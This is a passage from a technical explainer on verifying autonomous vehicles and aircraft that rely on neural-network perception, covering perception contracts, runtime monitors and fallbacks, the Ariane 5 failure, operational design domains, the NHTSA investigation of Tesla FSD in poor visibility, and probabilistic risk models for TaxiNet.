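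The brightness and the angle of the sun both vary, and nobody knew in advance which combinations were safe. The algorithm searches for the contract and the safe conditions together:

1. Sample about 40,000 combinations of aircraft position and lighting, render a picture for each, and run the perception system on it.
2. For each position, fit a ball around the typical estimate, large enough that at least 91% of all the samples fall inside.
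3. Put this contract in the place of the perception system and calculate everywhere the aircraft could go.
4. If it could leave the boxes, divide the starting positions into smaller sets, discard the lighting conditions with the largest errors, and repeat.

The search ended after 12 rounds with a contract, a set of lighting conditions and a proof that any estimates permitted by the contract keep the aircraft in its boxes. The second task was for a small drone to fly through a series of gates in fog and poor light, and it took 23 rounds. Li and colleagues then checked both results with new simulated flights:

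| | Landing | Gates |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates inside the contract, in the samples used to build it | 92.4% | 72.4% |
| Estimates inside the contract, in new flights under the accepted conditions | 98.6% | 93.6% |
| Safe flights under the accepted conditions | 30 of 30 | 20 of 20 |
| Unsafe flights under the discarded conditions | 8 of 10 | 19 of 20 |

The division between accepted and discarded conditions shows things about the landing system that an engineer might not guess. Landing was unreliable in very dim and very bright light, as one would expect. But it also failed at nearly normal brightness when the sun stood about 14 to 23 degrees above the runway, because the glare hid the points the network must detect. In dim light, the sun at the same angle helped by making the runway easier to see. No simple rule such as "land only above this brightness" describes the safe conditions.

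The proof applies only to landings in which every estimate lies inside the contract. The 30 new landings produced about 30,000 estimates, of which roughly 410 lay outside, or 14 per landing on average. In one landing, the aircraft left the set of positions that the analysis had calculated, though it stayed in its boxes. The evidence that the real perception system lands safely therefore comes from the simulations rather than from the proof, and 30 successes in 30 attempts are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 10% (at 95% confidence).

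The researchers aimed for only 70% conformance for the gates because the drone's perception was very sensitive to its conditions. A contract that more than a quarter of the samples violate is a weak premise for any safety proof.

Li and colleagues also give a statistical guarantee for the share of estimates inside the contract. With 40,000 samples, the true share should be at most about one percentage point below the measured share, with 99.9% confidence. The inequality behind this figure requires the contract to be chosen before the samples are drawn, but the algorithm fits the contract to the same samples. The resulting error is probably small because there are many samples and the contract is simple. The guarantee also holds only if positions and lighting conditions occur as often in use as in the sample, as Li and colleagues acknowledge.

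The landing study used only rendered pictures. Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*, added Google Earth images of Heathrow and O'Hare airports with different amounts of light and snow. They also strengthened the goal, requiring the aircraft to converge to within 3.6 metres of its intended path. They prove this with a Lyapunov function, a quantity that keeps shrinking until the aircraft is close enough. For both sets of images, they found conditions under which the proof succeeds. They again checked conformance by sampling.

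### What is gained, and what is still unproved

Deriving the condition from the safety property greatly reduces the number of variables involved. The lane-detection network that Hsieh and colleagues used takes colour images of 512 by 256 pixels, or 393,216 numbers, but the controller uses only two numbers derived from the network's output. A condition on those two numbers is the same whether the network has a thousand parameters or a billion, because neither the weakest-assumption algorithm nor the correctness proof for a perception contract uses the network's internal structure.

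Unlike membership of a region in pixel space, the new condition also concerns quantities relevant to safety, measured in metres and degrees. A tester can therefore take a picture with a known true position, run the network and check whether the condition allows the estimate. If every estimate meets the condition, the theorem about the whole vehicle follows directly, which was not true of the traffic-light proof.

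But this approach still relies on a form of the coverage premise. The TaxiNet requirement applies to every picture that the camera could take while the aircraft is right of the line and pointing right, including pictures of wet tarmac, long shadows and faded paint. Păsăreanu and colleagues judged this infeasible to prove. Hsieh, Li and colleagues, in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, expect fully formal verification of perception to remain difficult for the foreseeable future.

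Engineers can prove that a network meets a region contract, but they may be unable to show that the contract matters for safety. If they derive the condition from the safety property instead, they can show exactly why it matters, but they have to rely on samples to argue that the network meets it.

One could combine the two by giving the derived requirement to a verifier as the guarantee of a region contract. In the most demanding states, the verifier would then have to rule out only the six dangerous estimates rather than eight, so some regions that fail a test for a constant output might pass. Each proof would be easier, but the next camera image would still have to fall inside a verified region. The same restriction appeared in earlier work in control theory. *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (2019) bounds the error of a learned perception system under certain smoothness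 assumptions, but only in a neighbourhood of the training data.

"Infeasible" is perhaps too strong if someone can write down how the true state determines the image. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) treats a change of position as a geometric transformation of the image. It then calculates bounds on what the controller receives and where the system can go, proves that these bounds are sound, and demonstrates the method on benchmark control tasks. Li and colleagues mention a similar analysis of automated landing based on camera geometry, which gives strong guarantees but needs expert work for each application. Geometry describes how a runway changes shape as an aircraft approaches, but not the glare that made the landing system fail.

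When conformance fails, a system can violate safety in practice. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) used contracts to correct a cruise control system as it drove in simulation. A car in traffic doesn't know its true state, so the method inverts the contract to find the set of states that could have produced a given estimate, then acts on the most dangerous one. It prevented a safety violation in 33 of 45 scenarios where the original system had failed, and the corrected trips took only 2.8% longer on average. Miao and colleagues suggest that the other 12 failed because the learned contract did not always contain the true state.

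*Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (Sun, Yang and Mitra, 2023) tested the same reversal on a physical quadcopter. The quadcopter landed safely on its pad with the contract, and a controller without it failed. The contract contains the true position only "with high probability", so it can't serve as the premise of a proof that allows no exceptions.

### Contracts for systems with foundation models

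These conditions don't depend on the size of the network, so they are attractive for systems built on foundation models, which are very large networks trained on broad data for many tasks. Some driving and drone systems now use foundation models to interpret scenes or plan actions, but nobody can verify a whole model of this kind. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* proposes placing contracts at the interfaces around the model. The model would convert camera data into an explicit description of the objects in the scene, their positions and their relations, and conventional software would reason about that description.

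A contract at this interface would list the conditions under which the model should be reliable, such as sensor quality, weather and response time. It would also list the properties its output should have, such as a bounded position error. The output would include a measure of uncertainty, and the contract would allow "unknown" as an answer. Developers update these models often, and if a new version met the same contract, they might not have to repeat the rest of the safety argument.

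The proposal is a research agenda and doesn't report a system that works this way. It describes such contracts as documentation of what a component should do, and others then have to test or verify that the component does it. For a foundation model, the evidence that it meets the contract would have to come mostly from tests, as it does for the landing system.

Engineers can't simply apply the weakest-assumption algorithm to such an interface either. TaxiNet had at most 303 possible estimates, and the algorithm took 81.5 seconds on the largest case. A scene with 20 objects, each in one of 303 positions, has more than 10<sup>49</sup> possible descriptions. Engineers would have to reduce the interface to the few quantities that the controller uses, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest a reduction of this kind, which treats all outputs that lead to the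 same decision as one.

A smaller interface is easier to analyse, but it doesn't make the description accurate. If the model leaves a pedestrian out of the scene, the distance to the nearest obstacle is wrong, and a planner proved correct for every possible description can still drive into the pedestrian.

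## What happens when an input falls outside the region?

A proved contract guarantees nothing once its assumption fails, so a safe system has to detect the failure and respond to it. Both steps went wrong on the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, on 4 June 1996. About 40 seconds after the flight sequence started, the rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded.

### Ariane 5

Ariane 5 measured its orientation and movement with an inertial reference system whose software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. One routine aligned the system before launch and kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off. This let engineers restart an interrupted countdown quickly on Ariane 4. The routine had no use after lift-off on Ariane 5, but it stayed in the software.

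The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, in *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), traced the loss to this routine. It computed a value related to the rocket's horizontal velocity and converted it from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. Ariane 4's path kept the value within that limit. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, and about 37 seconds after ignition the conversion failed:

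1. The computer in the backup unit shut down.
2. About 0.05 seconds later, the active unit shut down for the same reason.
3. The active unit sent out diagnostic data, which the main computer interpreted as flight data.
4. The main computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and aerodynamic forces tore the rocket apart.

The engineers had identified seven variables whose conversion might fail and protected four of them. To limit the computer's workload, they had the software convert the other three without checking them first, reasoning that physical limits or a large safety margin would keep the values in range. That was true of Ariane 4, but nobody checked it against Ariane 5's trajectory, which the project partners had agreed to leave out of the unit's specification.

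The computer detected the failed conversion, but the specification required it to shut down after any such error. The designers had planned for random hardware faults, where an identical unit will probably still work if a part breaks in the first. But these two units ran the same software and measured the same motion, so the same value was too large for both. The Inquiry Board concluded that the shutdown was what "finally proved fatal", and that the units could have kept sending their best estimates instead. It also recommended identifying every implicit assumption in the flight software about the values it received.

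The rocket had an assumption that nobody monitored and a fallback designed for a different kind of failure. A system built on region contracts can have both problems.

### Testing whether an input is in a region

In 2018, Păsăreanu and colleagues called for guards that would address the first problem. They proposed generating the guards from the contracts' assumptions but left open what the fail-safe actions should be.

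The test itself is simple: compute the distance from the input to the region's centre and compare it with the radius. Suppose that the drone's five readings are 0.25, 0.30, 0.35, 0.30 and 0.40. The distance from the centre of the region with radius 0.28 is

|0.25 − 0.19| + |0.30 − 0.31| + |0.35 − 0.28| + |0.30 − 0.33| + |0.40 − 0.33| = 0.24

so the encounter is inside. This takes about 15 arithmetic operations. Even if all 125 fully safe regions belonged to the same network, testing them all would take fewer than 2,000 operations, far less work than running the network, which has 13,000 parameters.

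A guard needs more computation and memory to check images. With 1,800,000 values per image and 10,000 stored regions, it would need about 54 billion operations per image and 18 gigabytes of memory for the regions' centres. A powerful graphics processor could manage that, but the stored regions contain almost none of the pictures that a moving car takes, so the guard would trigger the fail-safe action on nearly every image.

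The test checks an input directly against the region's definition, so it can accept an outside input only through rounding at the boundary, and a slightly smaller radius removes that risk. But it checks only the numbers that the network receives. If a faulty sensor reports a distance of 0.25 when the true value is 0.60, the input can pass the test, and the proof then applies to the reported encounter rather than the real one.

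Detectors of unusual inputs or behaviour work differently. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) describes one for robots that gives each moment of a run a failure score and raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold. Engineers set the threshold using successful runs. In the simplest version, they record the highest score in each of 99 successful runs and use the 95th smallest as the threshold. If a new successful run is like the old ones, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold.

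This limits false alarms but not missed failures, because the calculation used no failed runs. It also requires new runs to be statistically similar to the old ones. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* acknowledges that this is only approximately true for new tasks, where a detector is most needed.

In the talk *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu describes another statistical guard, for the taxiing network TaxiNet. A learning algorithm looks for patterns in the network's internal activity that tend to accompany wrong estimates. Of 11,108 images, 9,125 passed the resulting check. The network's estimates for those images are more likely to be right, but they can still be wrong. After a set number of failed checks, the system aborts, for example by handing control to the pilot.

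### Intervening only when necessary

An input outside the verified regions is unproved but not necessarily unsafe, so a guard that intervenes every time will often do so unnecessarily. Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026), in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, add a second check to avoid this. Their robots use a foundation model to interpret images and instructions, and a tiny network with two layers of 32 units to choose the action. The tiny network receives the foundation model's summary and readings, such as laser distances, from separate safety sensors. The researchers analyse the tiny network for every possible summary, so the result holds however badly the foundation model misreads the scene.

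If the input lies in a certified region, the robot carries out the action immediately. Otherwise a program called a shield checks whether this particular action breaks a safety rule, and replaces it only if it does. In simulation, this removed all violations:

| Task | Possible inputs certified | Steps in which the shield changed the action | Violation rate without the shield | Success rate without and with the shield |
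|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor, custom model | 78.9% | 0.12% | 1.3% | 73.1%, 71.3% |
| Indoor, off-the-shelf model | 91.2% | 1.13% | 2.7% | 80.1%, 68.2% |
| Outdoor | 82.7% | 0.74% | 1.6% | 89.6%, 87.2% |

The off-the-shelf model had the largest certified share of possible inputs, yet its shield intervened most often and reduced its successes the most. The shield's effect depends on how often the robot enters the uncertified part and chooses an unsafe action there.

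Corsi and colleagues also tested a physical robot indoors. It collided in 27.8% of runs without the shield and in none of 18 runs with it, although with so few runs the true collision rate with the shield could be as high as about 15% (at 95% confidence). The test for whether an input lies in a certified region is exact, but the regions are not strictly verified, because the method finds them partly by sampling. The guarantee is that, with 99.99% confidence, at most 0.5% of their volume is unsafe.

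This approach depends on having a safety rule that a program can check while the system is running, such as "Don't drive forward if the laser detects something close ahead." A program can't check whether a traffic light is red in the same way, because the only evidence about the light is the image that the network may be misreading.

### The TaxiNet monitor

Păsăreanu and colleagues' 2023 monitor for TaxiNet checks only the network's estimates of position and heading, not the images. It stops the system when those estimates violate the condition derived from the aircraft's safety limits.

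The aircraft starts near the centre line, pointing straight ahead. Suppose the network wrongly places it left of the line. The controller turns right, which in the model takes the aircraft to the right of the line, pointing right. The next estimate must then be one of the three that make the controller turn left. If it isn't, the monitor stops the system before the controller acts on the estimate.

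Păsăreanu and colleagues checked the monitored system with PRISM, a model checker that can also calculate probabilities, and confirmed that the modelled aircraft never exceeds either limit. They then calculated how likely the monitor is to stop the aircraft, using error rates measured on the 11,108 images. This probability tends to 1 as the run gets longer, but it rises much more slowly for the more accurate of two versions of the network.

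Any network that keeps making dangerous errors will eventually trigger such a monitor. If the chance of triggering it is 1 in 1,000 at every step, the probability of a stop is 63% after 1,000 steps and over 99.99% after 10,000. For TaxiNet, the error rates printed with the monitor's code imply a stop after about 15 steps on average, if errors are independent. These are steps of the coarsest model, in which a single turn takes the aircraft from the centre to one side, so they don't correspond to single camera images.

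In this model, none of the monitor's stops are false alarms. The commands determine the aircraft's position exactly, so the estimates leave the permitted set only when the next move would take the aircraft past a limit. Without the monitor, the probability that the modelled aircraft exceeds a limit would therefore also tend to 1. The monitor prevents this by stopping the aircraft, but only a better network or controller can get it to the end of the taxiway. On a real taxiway, some stops would be unnecessary, because the coarse model exaggerates how quickly errors become dangerous.

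PRISM's result also depends on how the model represents a stop. In the model, nothing happens after the monitor enters its abort state, so the aircraft halts instantly. A real aircraft that taxis at 10 metres per second and brakes at 2 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop. If it points 12 degrees away from the line, it drifts about 5 metres sideways in that distance. An aircraft that was already 4 metres from the line would leave the taxiway while carrying out its safe action.

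### What a fallback needs

A monitor is only as good as the action it triggers. That action needs to meet three conditions:

- It is safe in the situation in which the monitor triggers it.
- The system has enough time to complete it.
- It has its own proof, which covers that situation and doesn't rely on the assumption that has just failed.

For a taxiing aircraft, stopping usually meets the first condition. An aircraft in flight can't stop, and a drone has no pilot on board to take over. If an encounter lies outside the drone network's verified regions, either flying straight on or turning may cause a collision. Ariane 5 could not stop, and its inertial reference units could not restart in flight, because a unit that has shut down can't easily work out the rocket's orientation again.

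Where no single action is always safe, engineers can use a second controller. In the Simplex architecture, a complex controller that nobody has fully verified normally runs the system, and a verified backup controller takes over when a monitor detects danger. The backup can be much less efficient because it rarely runs.

The second condition, enough time, determines when the monitor must act. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) distinguishes three sets of states, each inside the next: those in which the monitor does not intervene, those from which the fallback can recover, and those that are currently safe. The paper calls it a common error to confuse the last two.

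An invented example shows the difference. A system is safe while its deviation x is between −1 and 1. At each step the deviation grows by half, and the active controller adds a correction u:

next x = 1.5x + u

The fallback can apply corrections of up to 0.4 in either direction. From x = 0.9, its strongest correction leads to 1.35 − 0.4 = 0.95 and then to about 1.03, which is unsafe. It can reduce the deviation only if x starts below 0.8. The learned controller, which can apply up to 0.2, might push the wrong way just before the monitor's next check. From 0.4, that takes the system to 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8. The monitor therefore has to switch controllers before the deviation reaches 0.4:

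| Size of the deviation | Safe now? | Can the fallback recover? | Who should be in control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.4 | Yes | Yes | The learned controller |
| 0.4 to just under 0.8 | Yes | Yes | The fallback |
| 0.8 to 1 | Yes | No | Too late |
| Above 1 | No | No | Too late |

A monitor that triggered only when the deviation reached 1 would detect every violation too late to prevent it. To be useful, this monitor has to trigger earlier, which makes more than half of the safe range unusable.

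The monitor in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) gains time by looking ahead. It works with a certificate, a function whose values are meant to mark out an invariant set. The monitor calculates every state the system could reach within a certain time and checks the certificate only where it is needed, instead of verifying it everywhere in advance. If the fallback takes h seconds and the monitor observes the system every ε seconds, it has to look h + 2ε seconds ahead. One ε covers the calculation, and the other covers the wait for the next result.

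Henzinger and colleagues simulated one satellite approaching another. An attempt to verify one of the certificates in advance had not finished after two hours, but the monitor took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, and steps were 100 milliseconds apart. But the guarantee requires every check to finish in time, and they note that checks near the edge of the certified set can take longer. They add that a fail-safe may react too late if the system is already close to that edge.

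Looking further ahead also produces more warnings. For a certificate known to be faulty, the monitor raised a warning in 5 of 323 runs when it looked 4 seconds ahead, and in 181 when it looked 20 seconds ahead. A warning means that the certificate fails somewhere the satellite could go, though the satellite might never have gone there.

Ariane 5's backup unit failed the third condition. A fallback needs its own region, which has to contain every state in which the monitor might trigger it. Its assumption also has to hold despite whatever made the main component fail. If glare takes a camera image outside the verified regions, a backup controller that relies on the same camera is probably no safer. The shielded robots do better because their safety rules use laser distances or the robot's position and don't depend on the foundation model.

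### Acting for the worst case

Some systems can respond to uncertain perception without stopping or switching controllers. If the error in an estimate has a known bound, the system can calculate the set of states it might be in and choose an action that works for every state in that set.

Sun and colleagues' quadcopter had to land on a pad and switch off its motors within a box 10 centimetres wide and 5 centimetres high. It estimates the pad's position from a camera image, and a small neural network turns the estimate into an ellipsoid that should contain the true position. If the ellipsoid fits in the box, the quadcopter lands. Otherwise it flies to the near edge of the ellipsoid, where it can't yet hit the pad, and measures again. The calculation takes about 3 milliseconds on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer.

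The quadcopter landed safely in all 10 trials. When it trusted its first estimate instead, it failed in 9 of 10. Nothing guarantees that a new measurement will be better than the last, so in principle the quadcopter could keep measuring forever.

The ellipsoids are reliable only under conditions like those in which the network learned to draw them. Most of the perception error came from a delay between the camera and the system that tracked the quadcopter. The researchers increased this delay by enlarging the camera's image buffer, without retraining the network:

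| Buffer size | Ellipsoids that missed the true position |
|---|---|
| 1 (as in training) | 0.19% |
| 2 | 0.93% |
| 3 | 2.05% |
| 4 | 4.07% |
| 5 | 11.05% |

A change in one software setting thus made the error bound almost 60 times less reliable, and the quadcopter had no way to notice.

Miao and colleagues' cruise control acts on the most dangerous possible state, so if the car ahead may be anywhere from 20 to 35 metres away, it assumes a gap of 20 metres. Their safety proof requires that states can be ranked by risk, so that any action that keeps a riskier state safe also keeps a less risky one safe. Braking meets this requirement, because braking hard enough for a gap of 20 metres is also safe at 35. Steering does not meet it, because if the car may be at either edge of its lane, steering left is correct at the right edge but would take the car out of its lane at the left edge.

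The tests covered 54 combinations of three controllers, three tracks and six kinds of simulated weather. All 54 were safe with perfect perception, but only the nine in clear weather were safe with real perception. The other 45, in fog and rain, ended in a collision or outside the lane. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe: all 15 for one controller, 12 for another and only 6 for the third.

The proof assumes that the true state always lies inside the calculated set, but on test data it lay outside for about one estimate in eleven. The researchers attribute the remaining failures to such misses. But all three controllers used the same perception system and correction and ran in the same weather, so the choice of controller evidently affects either how often misses occur or how much harm they do.

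### When the monitor is wrong

A region membership test precisely checks available numbers, but many other assumptions, such as "the distance estimate is within half a metre of the truth", concern things the system can't observe directly. *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models* (2025) lists this limited observability among the main difficulties of building correct monitors, along with random sensor errors and limited time and memory. It also points out that a monitor is itself safety-critical and needs extensive checking. Monitors would need the same checking if foundation models drafted their rules from requirements, contracts and counterexamples, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* suggests they could.

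A proof about a whole vehicle usually rests on several assumptions. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021) proposes splitting them into parts that separate monitors can check, then combining the monitors' confidence into a single figure. This matters because the monitors' errors add up. If a proof needs five assumptions and the monitor for each is wrong 1% of the time, at least one monitor may be wrong up to 5% of the time.

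Errors also accumulate over time. A monitor that checks ten times a second, with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm at each check, has a 99.8% chance of raising at least one within a minute. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) therefore limits the probability of a false alarm over all checks together. A simple way is to allow a 0.5% chance at the first check, 0.25% at the second, 0.125% at the third and so on, which never adds up to more than 1%. Later checks then need increasingly strong evidence to raise an alarm.

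The order of the calculations can also affect how large a safety margin is needed. Suppose a robot must show that it stayed at least 2 metres from a wall during the last ten steps, and a network estimates each distance from images. A monitor can apply a margin to each of the ten estimates and then take the smallest result, or take the smallest estimate first and apply one margin to that. The second margin can be smaller, because the error in the minimum is never larger than the largest of the ten errors. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (2026) compares both types of monitor. The first type can handle any rule in the paper's specification language, but the second can handle only rules built from a set chosen in advance.

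False alarms may seem harmless compared with missed failures, but every alarm puts the system in the hands of its fallback. If the proof rules out accidents while its assumptions hold, then for a single trip

chance of an accident ≤ chance that an assumption fails unnoticed + chance that the monitor raises an alarm and the fallback fails

Suppose an assumption fails on 1 trip in 1,000, the monitor misses 5% of these failures and raises an alarm on 1 trip in 50, and the fallback fails once in every 1,000 uses. The bound is 1/20,000 + 1/50,000, or about 1 accident in 14,000 trips. A more sensitive monitor might miss half as many failures but raise an alarm on 1 trip in 10. The bound would then be 1/40,000 + 1/10,000, or 1 in 8,000, which is weaker because the fallback is used more often.

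## How are regions tied to conditions in the world, such as light and weather?

Nobody can tell a driver to use a system only when the camera image lies within a certain distance of a stored picture. Operators and regulators describe limits in terms such as daylight, rain and type of road, while region contracts describe them as distances between lists of numbers. To connect the two, a proof would need a premise such as:

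if it is daylight, then x lies in a verified region

Here x is the camera image. This is the coverage premise of the traffic-light proof, restricted to one condition, and no one has proved it for a camera on a real road.

A verified region and a description of conditions group images differently. Suppose a passing cloud makes every pixel 20% darker, so a pixel at brightness level 120 drops to 96. The new picture still shows a dry street at noon, but it lies far outside a verified region that allows changes of only a few levels. A verifier could check every dimmed version of one stored picture, because a single number describes the dimming, but that wouldn't cover the next picture from a moving car.

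"Daylight" can also be too broad a category. The landing system described earlier failed at nearly normal brightness when the sun was low, so calling it either safe or unsafe in daylight would be wrong.

For this step, researchers therefore mostly replace proof with measurement. They choose a condition, collect images under it and count how often the network is wrong. This gives a probabilistic guarantee that depends on how closely those images resemble the ones the system later receives.

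### Operational design domains

An operational design domain is the set of conditions in which engineers intend a system to operate. The standard definition for cars, in J3016 from the engineering association SAE International, includes limits on environment, geography and time of day, and any road or traffic features that must be present or absent. For example, a domain might be "motorways, by day, without snow". A manufacturer can declare such a domain without proving anything about the images that cameras will record there.

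The EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles (2022/1426) lets the manufacturer set the boundaries of the vehicle's operational design domain, but requires the vehicle to recognise certain conditions, including rain, snow, fog, light intensity and road markings. The vehicle must also respond when it is outside its domain, and anticipate leaving it where possible. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers cars that keep their lane without constant supervision, requires the manufacturer to declare how far ahead the sensors can detect other vehicles. The car must detect weather or light that shortens this distance and compensate, for example by slowing down or returning control to the driver.

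The European Union Aviation Safety Agency applies the concept to individual machine-learning components. In its 2024 guidance, the agency asks developers to specify the range and distribution of a component's inputs and to monitor during operation whether inputs stay within them. In November 2025 it began consulting on formal specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation.

These texts call for something closer to a runtime monitor for the declared conditions, and none requires a proof that every image recorded under those conditions lies in a verified region. Some conditions are easy to monitor independently of the network, since a clock gives the time of day and a rain sensor detects rain. Glare and dust are harder to monitor independently in a car that relies on cameras alone, because the evidence for them comes from the same cameras they impair.

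### Tesla's driving software in poor visibility

The US road regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is investigating a possible failure of such a monitor. Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" software (FSD) steers, accelerates and brakes under a driver's supervision. In mid-2021 Tesla began to switch from cameras and radar to cameras alone. It also added a runtime monitor, a program meant to detect when visibility is too poor and warn the driver, who serves as the fallback.

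NHTSA opened a preliminary investigation into Tesla's FSD software in October 2024, after four crashes. It had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, by the time it closed that stage on March 18, 2026, according to its report *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). In the crashes investigators reviewed, the software failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's analysis suggested that an update it began developing in June 2024 might have made a difference in three of the nine. NHTSA thinks the count may be too low because gaps in Tesla's data and labelling prevented a uniform search for crashes with FSD switched on.

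A late alert leaves the fallback too little time. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared from 30 metres per second (108 km/h) travels about 109 metres before stopping. To avoid hitting a stationary car ahead, the driver needs the alert at least 3.6 seconds before the collision would occur.

The case is now an engineering analysis. NHTSA (2026) says it focuses on whether the software can detect degraded visibility and alert the driver "with sufficient time to respond". Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* reports that this stage covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and typically precedes a recall.

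In July 2026 the regulator sent Tesla a list of questions, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). Several of them amount to a request for the boundaries of an operational design domain. Tesla has to state which kinds of reduced visibility

- may weaken the software's ability to detect the path ahead,
- cause no handover, because the software recognises them and keeps driving,
- cause a handover to the driver,
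- escape the software's notice altogether.

For each handover condition, Tesla must also give the times between the first appearance of the obstruction, its detection, the alert and the handover. NHTSA wants the maximum detection distance in clear weather, fog, smoke and glare. NHTSA doesn't count rain or darkness as reduced visibility if wipers or headlights can deal with them.

In the letter, NHTSA quotes public statements that include no such boundaries, such as Elon Musk's "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", and asks whether they are accurate. It asks what Tesla did to reduce false alarms, and whether those changes caused the software to miss more cases of poor visibility. It also asks why Tesla changed one alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024.

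Tesla's answers were due on August 12. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026), dated August 6, gave the company more time for some of them. At that point the regulator had not concluded that the cars were defective.

### Separate error rates for bright and dark images

Even with a good monitor, a network will sometimes be wrong under permitted conditions. An ordinary perception contract gives no assurance for a run if even one estimate violates it, and the landing system produced about 14 such estimates per landing. A probabilistic model can include the wrong estimates and be used to calculate how likely they are to together cause a failure.

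In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues divided the test images for the taxiing network TaxiNet into a bright set and a dark set. The network assigned the aircraft's heading to the correct one of three ranges in 91.25% of the bright images but only 53.87% of the dark ones.

They then built a separate model for each kind of light. Each is a Markov chain, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current one:

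1. Divide the aircraft's possible situations into 15 states, from five ranges of position and three of heading. Add a failure state for an aircraft that exceeds either of its safety limits.
2. For each true state, count how often the network gives each possible estimate. This produces a table with a row for every true state and a column for every estimate.
3. Divide each count by the total of its row to get a probability.
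4. Work out which command the controller gives for each estimate and where that command takes the aircraft. If 70% of the estimates in some state make it go straight, 20% make it turn left and 10% make it turn right, the chain moves to the three resulting states with those probabilities.

Besides differing in overall accuracy, the tables show that the network's errors in dark images favour one side. When the aircraft was near the line and pointing straight, the network classified 964 bright images correctly and wrongly placed the heading to that side in 44. For dark images, the counts were 499 and 621. An error that favours one side is more dangerous than random noise because the controller keeps correcting in the same wrong direction.

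The next table shows the probability of failure over two stretches of 20 steps each. The aircraft has at least a 90% chance of starting near the line and pointing straight, and the calculation assumes the worst case for the remaining 10%.

| First stretch | Second stretch | Worst-case probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Bright | Bright | 0.030 |
| Bright | Dark | 0.323 |
| Dark | Bright | 0.368 |
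| Dark | Dark | 0.551 |
| Pooled | Pooled | 0.307 |

In the published results for individual starting states, an aircraft that starts near the line and pointing straight has a 0.009 probability of failing over two bright stretches, and one that starts in the worst state has a 0.221 probability. Since the worst start has a probability of 0.1, the overall probability of failure is 0.9 × 0.009 + 0.1 × 0.221 = 0.030, and almost three quarters of that risk comes from the worst start.

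For the last row, Watson and colleagues put all the images in one table, as earlier work had done. The resulting model would be correct if the light were drawn at random at every step, in proportion to the numbers of bright and dark images. On a real taxiway, an aircraft in the dark at one step will probably still be in the dark at the next. The pooled figure is about ten times the risk in bright light and little more than half the risk in the dark, so it's wrong for both. An operator who saw only this figure would also have no reason to consider restricting the system to bright light.

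A pooled accuracy figure also depends on the mix of images in the dataset. With equal numbers of bright and dark images, TaxiNet's heading accuracy would be about 73%. If nine out of ten images were bright, the same network would score about 88%.

Even when the conditions are separated, the chain still treats errors at successive steps as independent once the state and the light are known. Suppose the network is wrong 10% of the time, and three errors in a row take the aircraft off the taxiway. If the errors are independent, the chance that three given steps all go wrong is 1 in 1,000. But if a long shadow causes the error and stays in view for all three steps, the chance could be as high as 1 in 10. Consecutive camera images usually share most of their content, so the true risk may be far from the calculated one.

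Watson and colleagues advise taking the high failure probabilities "with a grain of salt", since their models are much simpler than the real systems. They treat light as either bright or dark, and leave gradual changes such as dusk to future work. The large difference between the two conditions is better supported than any individual probability.

### How risk accumulates

Operators seldom know in advance how long the light will last or in what order conditions will change. Watson and colleagues therefore have a rule that covers any sequence. It resembles the segment-by-segment proof for the racing car, except that each link may fail with some probability. The rule uses distributions, which are lists of how likely the aircraft is to be in each state. It needs a set of allowed distributions with two properties, which must hold for every kind of stretch:

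- From any allowed starting distribution, the probability of failure during the stretch is at most e.
- If the aircraft doesn't fail, the distribution of its state at the end of the stretch is allowed too.

The aircraft then survives the first stretch with probability at least 1 − e. If it does, it begins the second stretch from an allowed distribution, so the same bound applies again. After k stretches,

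probability of failure ≤ 1 − (1 − e)<sup>k</sup>

A small example in the paper has two states. In one stretch, a system in the first state fails with probability 0.2, stays there with probability 0.6 and moves to the second with probability 0.2. A system in the second state fails with probability 0.1, stays with probability 0.7 and moves to the first with probability 0.2. A distribution is allowed if it assigns neither state a probability above 0.7.

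The worst allowed starting distribution puts probability 0.7 on the first state and 0.3 on the second, which gives a failure probability of 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.17. (The paper's bound of 0.15 is too low.) Runs that survive are in the first state with probability 0.58 and in the second with probability 0.42, which is also an allowed distribution. For two stretches, the rule gives a bound of 1 − 0.83², or about 0.311, while the exact worst case is 0.301. The bound is slightly too high because it assumes that the second stretch also begins from the worst allowed distribution, but the surviving runs are less likely to fail than that.

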